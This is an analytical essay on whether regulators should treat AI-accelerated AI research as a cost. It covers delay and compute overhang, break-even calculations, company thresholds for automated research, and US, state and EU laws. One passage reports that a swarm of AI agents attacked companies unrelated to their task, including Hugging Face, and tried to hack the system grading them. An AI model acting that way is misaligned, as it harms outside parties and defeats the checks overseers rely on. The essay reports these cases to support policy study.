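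How much a regulator should worry about displacement depends heavily on the length of the delay. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). These views are compatible because a lead of several months is long enough to absorb the two-month delay from refusing A, but not a delay of ten years.

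### Would progress jump after a delay?

Another objection is that a delay only postpones progress. Factories keep making chips while developers wait, so unused computing power builds up, which is known as a compute overhang. When the agency lets developers continue, they can immediately train much larger models. Society would then have less time to adjust to each new capability than if progress had been steady.

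*Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, progress catches up with the curve it would have followed without the pause. In the other, it resumes at the old rate, so a one-year pause leaves capabilities one year behind permanently. The essay puts the truth somewhere in between.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that compute and software normally contribute equally to progress, and that an agency halts all frontier training and research for a year. When the halt ends, developers can recover half of the lost year immediately by using the chips made during it, but they still lack a year of software improvements. They would recover more than half if researchers had kept improving software during the halt, and less if chipmakers had cut production.

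*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to expect software to fall behind as well. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more chips. If it could, software could keep improving while compute was limited, and the jump after the limit ended would be larger.

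There is little historical precedent for a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external halted progress and faster growth followed. It found only one, the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers broke few records until 1963, when a jet-powered car set one for the first time. Record speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

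AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled staff move elsewhere, and manufacturers make less of an input when a major customer stops buying it. The last reason applies less well to AI in 2026, because companies also need chips to serve existing customers. If an agency halted only the training of new models, chipmakers would still have plenty of orders. The historical record is therefore only moderate evidence against an overhang, and AI Impacts still considers one plausible.

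The timing and form of a slowdown matter too. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing too early and then resuming may not add time when it is most needed, and may even reduce it. It argues instead for limits that loosen gradually, which would also let developers start using stockpiled chips a few at a time.

A single refusal is unlikely to create a large overhang, because other developers can use the chips. The overhang objection therefore partly conflicts with the claim that others would take over the work. But a developer can make up lost time by itself if the agency delays only one step. In Lifland's model, delaying a developer's main training run by six weeks while its research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, but even if it were a week, the developer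 would have recovered most of the six weeks.

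## Should a regulator count faster progress as a cost?

If a permit brings a new capability forward by two months, people have two fewer months to prepare for it, but they also get its benefits that much sooner. Whether the earlier arrival does more harm than good depends on how much safer the extra time would have made the world.

### The case for more time

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among them, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories warned that automated research could speed up AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because competition discourages any company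 or country from doing so alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

Some critics thought the letter was too mild. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. Soares argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

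Amodei signed the letter, and in September he went further by calling for a slowdown. He still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, that year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling later ones. He gives two reasons for supporting a slowdown now. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked companies unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

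He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes a similar view. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his statement that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

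Amodei's argument about 2023 also supports some acceleration. If safety researchers learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023, the progress since 2023 has helped them. A commenter in Mowshowitz's post on the letter thinks a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that six extra months now might be decisive, because AI agents have made the best alignment researchers he knows much faster. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a month of delay is worth more once the available models resemble the ones people are worried about.

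AI does much less to speed up public institutions. A legislature still has to hold hearings and votes, and a hospital still has to train its staff. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. Samuel Hammond, also quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that automating AI research removes the gaps that slow human work used to leave between new models. Those gaps gave researchers time to test each model and companies time to strengthen their defences.

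However, institutions may not use the time they get. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the US government became a gatekeeper for AI only after Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. If governments mostly react to what AI has already done, a delay before the next shock might achieve little. An agency that counts lost time as a cost should therefore be able to name who would have used it, and for what. Drake Thomas of Anthropic gives a fairly concrete list: independent auditors with practice, better methods for understanding what happens inside models, stronger controls on their behaviour, and preparation against engineered diseases.

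### The case for getting there sooner

The main harm of delay is that people wait longer for the benefits, and some die before they arrive. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The value of getting a model one month earlier is hard to estimate, and Guthmann (2026) writes in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* that he has not seen a great analysis of the question. People keep their existing models during a delay, so society loses only what the next model would have added. For medicine, that loss may be smaller than it seems. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that many new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most patients. If trials are the bottleneck, getting a model a month earlier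 will bring cures forward by less than a month.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that spends 7.5 months purely on safety research and then continues as it would have done. Its customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have got from its AI services over five years, or about two and a half months' worth. The loss is smaller than the delay because the developer's computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so it can later develop models at the original speed with a smaller share of its chips. The estimate covers only AI services, not cures or other discoveries, and depends on assumptions about how quickly those services improve.

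Faster progress can also help defenders, as it did when Anthropic's partners used Mythos to fix software flaws. A US government programme now provides 30 days' early access to new models. A lead over rival states has a similar value. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the US lead over China, partly to allow more time to manage the risks. But a lead provides that time only if someone is willing to use it up by slowing down later. A company that speeds up now in order to be careful later should be able to say when it will stop and what would make it stop.

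### How well do we understand the risk?

In August 2026 Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, examined the claims in the letter. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less was known about how far automation would speed up progress in capabilities or what risks it would bring. METR's November assessment of Anthropic has since strengthened the evidence that AI speeds up this progress, but it doesn't show how dangerous the extra speed is.

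Fist and colleagues describe two ways in which automated research could increase risk. It could make dangers arrive sooner, and it could leave people with less oversight of the work. Only the first is about pace. A regulator could address much of the second by requiring people to review what the AI systems do, even if capabilities kept improving just as quickly.

Fist and colleagues identify three possible harms from faster progress. Attackers might gain a new ability before anyone can build defences, developers might fall behind in monitoring and controlling their own models, or one company's internal models might become so much better than everyone else's that the company gains dangerous economic or political power. Fist and colleagues find all three plausible but hard to evaluate, and they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments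 did it badly. They still recommend preparing, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

### A break-even rule

A regulator doesn't need to know the exact risk to compare these costs and benefits. A month's delay is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > one month's benefits.

If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as losing a month's benefits, a one-month delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. That ratio treats a catastrophe as equal to losing only about 830 years of benefits. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could end human history, and who cares about future generations, would probably choose a much larger number.

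Delay has to reduce the chance of a disaster by much more to be justified if society can recover from that disaster. Suppose a takeover of the internet would cost $300 billion and a month's benefits are worth $10 billion. The loss is 30 times the monthly benefit, so a one-month delay has to reduce the chance of a takeover by more than 3.3 percentage points. The rule therefore supports delay mainly for harms that are permanent or nearly permanent.

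Any estimate of how much a slowdown reduces risk must also account for any danger the delay adds. Gan separates "state hazard", the danger for each month that a model of a given capability is in use, from "step hazard", the danger of moving to a more capable one. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. It therefore increases total risk unless someone uses the extra months to make AI safer. Gan notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) also separate risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress.

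In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner (2020) argues that faster growth might be safer in the long run. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth shortens this period, and can raise the chance of long-term survival even if it increases the danger at first. The result depends on societies spending more on safety as they get richer. Such spending is much less likely to help if AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, as in Gan's scenario.

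### What drives the economic models

Charles Jones (2024) asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

A simple example shows why. Let *c* be consumption relative to today, let a year of life today be worth 5 units, and let death be worth 0. In one version a year of life is worth 5 + ln *c*, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. In the other it is worth 6 − 1/*c*, so extra wealth loses its value faster and can never add more than 1 unit. People should accept a one-off risk of extinction of up to 1 − 5/(value of a year afterwards):

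| Consumption after AI | Acceptable risk, value 5 + ln *c* | Acceptable risk, value 6 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 times today's | 58% | 17% |

In the second version, making people another hundred times richer hardly changes the risk they should accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a fuller model. When extra wealth loses its value faster than in the logarithmic version, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

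Jones finds that people should accept far more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra luxuries do. Bostrom's calculation allows much more risk still. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would extend this to 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

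That figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research continues, the best delay is often between a few months and several years. It is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress usually means that waiting achieves too little. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. But the result depends on counting only the interests of people alive today, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper he showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count.

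Combining Bostrom's model with Gan's gives a rough test of the break-even rule. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. He chose this figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a set of safety rules could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and he models those rules as a year's delay. Nobody has measured the real effect, so the table also shows results for safety research that is only a tenth as productive.

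Bostrom's model gives the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-month delay. With a life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate, each person has a 0.21% chance of dying in a given month. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the delay has to reduce it by about 0.21% × (1 − *p*), because people who die waiting lose a long life only if the launch would have gone well. The table also includes a small correction for the month people live through while they wait. All reductions are in percentage points.

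| Chance of catastrophe without delay | Reduction from a month's delay, Gan's productivity | Reduction, a tenth of that productivity | Reduction needed, Bostrom's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

If Gan's figure is right, a month's delay is worthwhile in every row, even for someone who cares only about the lifespans of people alive today. If safety research is a tenth as productive as that, the delay is clearly worthwhile at 75%, about break-even at 25%, and not worthwhile at 10% or 5%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, and in that range whether the delay is worthwhile depends on which productivity figure is right. But if a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as losing a month's benefits, the delay needs to reduce the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, and it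 is worthwhile in every case.

Bostrom's constant death rate probably overstates the harm of waiting. It implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but the 170,000 deaths a day he cites come to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With the real death rate, the reduction needed in the last two rows falls to about 0.05 points, so even the less productive research would justify a month's delay at a 10% risk, but not at 5%.

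These calculations assume that all frontier developers wait. Refusing one applicant while its rivals continue would reduce the risk by much less. Catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control in Gan's model and the death of everyone in Bostrom's.

### When a month matters most

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause, sometimes for only a few months.

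A plan to hurry now and pause later works only if developers can stop when they reach the dangerous stage. "Pacing the Frontier" says the world does not yet have the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. Without those tools, a developer that hurries may just reach the dangerous stage sooner, with its rivals close behind and nobody willing to wait.

Extra time near the end is probably more valuable than extra time earlier. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. Research from earlier months still protects people during that period, so early delay also helps, but an agency should be more concerned about a model that shortens the final stage than about one that makes that stage start earlier by the same amount.

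### Speeding up protection relative to danger

Faster progress is less of a problem if protective technology speeds up more than dangerous technology. Advocates of *differential technological development* want to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up defences, holding back the most dangerous capabilities, or both. For AI, that could mean moving researchers and chips from capability research to alignment.

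In Gan's model, how much a one-month pause in capability research reduces later danger depends on how the developer uses its chips. If it uses them all to serve customers, the pause removes about 4% of the danger, because the developer still learns something from its existing models. If it moves the chips from capability research to safety research, the pause removes about 17%. A developer could also move chips from serving customers to safety research without slowing capabilities at all. In the model, raising safety research's share of chips from 5% to 25% would make it about 1.6 times as productive. Returns diminish, so even using every chip would make it only 2.7 times as productive.

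Protective and dangerous progress are much harder to separate inside a single general-purpose model. An AI system that can find a software flaw for a defender can find the same flaw for an attacker. Getting access first helps the defender, if there is time to install the repair. Fist and colleagues think this head start can work for software but would be much less effective in biology, because people can't simply patch their bodies against a new virus. The same model might therefore make one field safer and another more dangerous.

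Alignment research raises the same difficulty, because an AI system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably do the same for capabilities. Amodei calls current models a "gold mine of insight" into both how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so even studying their failures may help developers build more capable ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) accounts for a related effect by letting the productivity of safety research change with model capability.

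An applicant's promise that its model will speed up safety research is weak evidence that the model will make the world safer, because the model may speed up capability research just as much. A commitment to devote a fixed share of the applicant's chips to alignment, or to give defenders access several months before the public, would be stronger evidence, since it would change which work benefits from the faster progress.

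## Which laws and company policies already respond to acceleration?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for how far AI may speed up AI research before they take extra precautions, and each company judges for itself when it has reached that threshold. Governments have mostly written laws about particular disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Some of these laws cover models a developer uses only in-house. But no law in force in the US or the EU expressly allows an agency to block or delay a model because it would speed up AI research.

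### How Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research that Anthropic can meet in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Alternatively, there could be "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

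- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- AI automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

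Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. If compute still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient.

The choice of baseline can change the result. Doubling the rate expected without AI means a progress multiplier of 2. METR's central estimates for October 2026 have Anthropic moving at twice its past pace, but they imply a multiplier of only about 1.7. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.7 times its past pace for the multiplier to reach 2. If the threshold is double the rate expected without AI, the company was close to it in October but had not clearly crossed it.

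Anthropic changed the definition in July 2026 to address a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but help from AI keeps it steady. The multiplier is 2, yet the company is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which it intends as a sign that dramatic recursive self-improvement has begun. An agency reviewing permits would need a different test, because a capability that would have taken a year without AI would still arrive six months sooner.

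The threshold had changed before. In February 2026, it was for AI to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that this meant doubling the rate at which capabilities improve, although readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar. The current version no longer names a fixed period, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would be moving without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic can revise the threshold again with its board's approval, so a regulator that relied on company thresholds would be relying on definitions that the companies can change.

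### Anthropic's declaration in November 2026

Anthropic declared in its share-sale filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the filing changed. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. The November version kept that admission but dropped a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. On 9 November, the day before that filing, Anthropic had judged in the safety report for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements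 can be true, since the safety report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores measure the results of research that has already happened, so a company that waits for a clear trend will take precautions late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions prevented METR from publishing the company's forecasts.

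The declaration also exposed a gap in the policy. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only when it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. But dramatic acceleration describes the company's pace, so Anthropic can meet the threshold without deciding that any one model has crossed it. This seems to have been its position in November.

### What Anthropic has promised to do

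At the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that developers show that neither state-backed attackers nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't, because less careful rivals might then lead AI development.

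These measures may make fast research safer, but they don't require Anthropic to slow down. The policy commits the company to delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, and its own are worse. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless rivals, when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

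Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their argument depends heavily on what other developers are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve.

Amodei has since announced a measure that does affect pace. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow. The company had not added the delay to its policy by 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current.

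### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

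Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels. One applies when AI has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, and the other when AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| Company | Pace that meets the threshold | Baseline | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | Expected pace without AI, and fastest past pace without AI | More security, monitoring and outside review; delay in two situations |
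| OpenAI, Critical level | 5 times, for several months | Progress in 2024 | Halt development until it has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | More security, and a safety review before public release or large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's threshold has the strictest consequence but is much harder to reach. A developer moving at three times its 2024 pace would gain two extra years of progress every year without reaching the Critical level on speed alone. At the High level, OpenAI must strengthen security but does not have to stop development. Google has more freedom to interpret its threshold, because it has not put a number on "substantially". In October, Google found that its progress had not significantly accelerated, which suggests that it had not reached the threshold by then, even if AI was doing much of the work.

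The companies also judge their own compliance. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff makes recommendations and the leadership decides. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that self-improvement was the only risk category for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safety report listed no outside evaluators. Outsiders had tested the model's biological and cyberattack skills. The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards that would allow development to resume. These criticisms are fair, though testing a model alone would reveal little about how fast the company is progressing.

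OpenAI's definitions may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after the Hugging Face attack and a finding that another unreleased model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### State laws and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, so a developer can't avoid the law by keeping a model in-house.

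But the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model escaping its developer's control. Developing the next model three months sooner doesn't meet this definition. A developer might still have to consider research automation if it made one of these incidents more likely, for example because staff could no longer check what the AI systems were doing.

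SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework describes its own approach and may use different definitions of catastrophic risk. A company that ignored its own threshold for research automation would therefore probably break the law only if it had also put that threshold in the document that covers its legal duties.

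New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally voted to ban developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act doesn't treat faster research as a harm in itself either.

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any other law in force to addressing research automation. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and most of the leading companies have agreed to do this by following a Code of Practice. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. It also recognises that people could lose control of AI if systems create or improve other AI systems on their own. Companies that signed the code therefore have to consider research automation,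 but only as a possible cause of other harms.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can ask a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A serious risk from automated research could in principle justify such a request. But the duties generally apply only when a company puts a model on the EU market. They would probably not cover a US developer that used a model only for its own research in California, even if the model greatly sped up development of its next one.

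### Has the US government introduced licensing?

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for frontier models. The order states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits for developing or releasing models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government has introduced licensing anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to news reports.

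The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that the president can use this power in secret and without clear rules, which would let him favour some companies and punish others. The government has not published the framework.

The argument is persuasive for public release, because a company that has just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market is likely to agree to a "voluntary" delay. But the arrangement is a poor template for controlling acceleration. The government's concern was mainly cybersecurity, and the delay to GPT-5.6 restricted customers' access without stopping OpenAI's researchers from using the model. While the framework remains secret, outsiders also can't tell whether officials consider a model's effect on research.

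### Would the FRONTIER Act allow the government to stop acceleration?

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It had not become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would require large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. To register, a developer would only have to file a statement about its ownership and contacts and pay a fee. The bill contains no power to reject the statement because of what the model can do.

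The Secretary of Commerce could, however, issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. The order could apply only to particular uses, which would be useful to an agency worried about acceleration. The Secretary could ban a developer from using a model for AI research, for example, while customers continued to use it for other work.

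But the Secretary could use it only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the bill's definition of catastrophe is almost the same as California's. Using a model to build a dangerous successor arguably contributes to a disaster the successor later causes. The bill's wording may allow this argument, because the model involved in the disaster doesn't have to be the one the developer was using. It would be much harder to show that the disaster was imminent, since the successor might not exist yet. The Secretary would therefore have little chance of stopping a model just because it was speeding up research.

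Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an emergency order would also cover modified versions of the restricted model and any new model that a developer subject to the order trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. This would prevent those developers from getting around the order by distilling the restricted model into a new one. The order wouldn't cover a model whose training software the restricted model had written earlier, because writing the software is different from supplying the training data.

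Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a developer's use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these emergency orders. This might prevent a repeat of the export controls on Mythos and Fable, depending on the government's reasons. States could not impose new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting. Outside evaluation includes any requirement to get approval before developing or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk, so states probably could not require permits for frontier models. Illinois's SB 315 could also be affected if it imposes new duties in these areas.

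Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The government would have even less chance to act against acceleration than it would under the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary issue an order first and the developer challenge it afterwards. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

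### California's proposal on recursive self-improvement

California's AB 1, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would go further than any of these. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would strengthen SB 53 and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies, toughen enforcement and lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

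The new category of risk could considerably expand developers' duties. Under SB 53, a developer has to assess and manage the risks of automated research only if it might lead to one of the listed disasters. If recursive self-improvement is itself a catastrophic risk, the developer has to assess and manage it without first identifying how it could lead to a disaster that kills 50 people. Because the existing law covers internal use, this duty could apply even to a model that is never released.

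Much will depend on how the final law defines recursive self-improvement. A very broad definition could cover every developer that uses AI to write code, while a narrow one might apply only once people are barely involved in AI research, by which time AI may have been speeding it up for years. Even a good definition would cover only some of the acceleration that regulators might want to control. If a developer's current model brings its next one forward by three months but the effect doesn't grow from one generation to the next, that is acceleration without recursive self-improvement. A release can also speed up progress without recursive self-improvement by helping rivals catch up or paying for more chips.

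The lower compute threshold would partly offset better algorithms. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, training a model that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 about 27 months later. With a fixed threshold of 10^26, developers could eventually build equally capable models without being covered.

The speaker of the California assembly is a co-author of AB 1, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the bill, expects it to pass in a similar form once its technical problems have been fixed. It still has to pass both houses and reach the governor, and the legislature generally can't act on a new bill for 30 days. Legislators will also consider SB 27, a companion bill that would limit the pace of AI development directly. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, California would probably lose the power to require AB 1's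 outside evaluators. The state might still be able to limit the pace of development, because such a limit doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas that the federal bill would close to the states.

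## What evidence could a regulator obtain and check?

AI companies hold nearly all the evidence about acceleration. A regulator could require applicants to submit it, but would first have to decide what to ask for. No single measure shows how much sooner the next model will arrive, which is what the regulator wants to know.

### What each measure misses

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and recommends combining several, so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another. The table compares six measures an agency could ask for.

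| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks AI completes unaided | What the model can do | How staff use it, and what else slows research |
| Controlled comparison of teams with and without AI | Uplift on the chosen tasks | Whether faster tasks lead to faster progress |
| Staff surveys | How people use AI in everyday work | The true size of the uplift |
| Computing power by purpose | How much AI labour the developer uses | Whether that labour achieves anything |
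| Human review of AI-written code | Whether people still check the research | How fast the research is going |
| Trend of a capability index | Whether models are improving faster | The cause, and the effect of the newest model |

Testing how well models do research tasks is fairly cheap, and companies already publish many results. But most of these results cover software engineering, and scores depend on the tools and instructions a tester gives the model. Companies try to get the best out of their models when they want to impress customers, but a permit applicant could use poor tools or allow too little time to make its progress look slow. The agency should therefore run the tests itself or supervise them.

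A controlled comparison comes closest to measuring uplift. For a permit decision, the comparison should be between the new model and the developer's previous one, since staff would keep using the old model if the agency refused the permit. Nobody would have to work without AI, which would also avoid the problem that spoiled METR's later trial.

However, a new model may speed up work only slightly more than the old one. If the old model makes work 1.3 times as fast and the new one 1.5 times, the gain is only about 15%. Suppose two thirds of research tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the median task. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial then needs about 800 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% gain, but only about 95 for a 50% gain. METR's trial in early 2025 had 246 tasks. At three hours each, 1,600 tasks would take 60 researchers about two weeks,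 which a large company could manage. Adjusting for each task's expected length would reduce the number of tasks needed.

Records of computing power are harder to distort than opinions, because a regulator can check them against bills and logs. If AI is taking over research, a developer will probably use more of its compute to run AI systems internally, and spend more on compute relative to salaries. But both figures can also rise because agents waste compute or chips have become cheaper.

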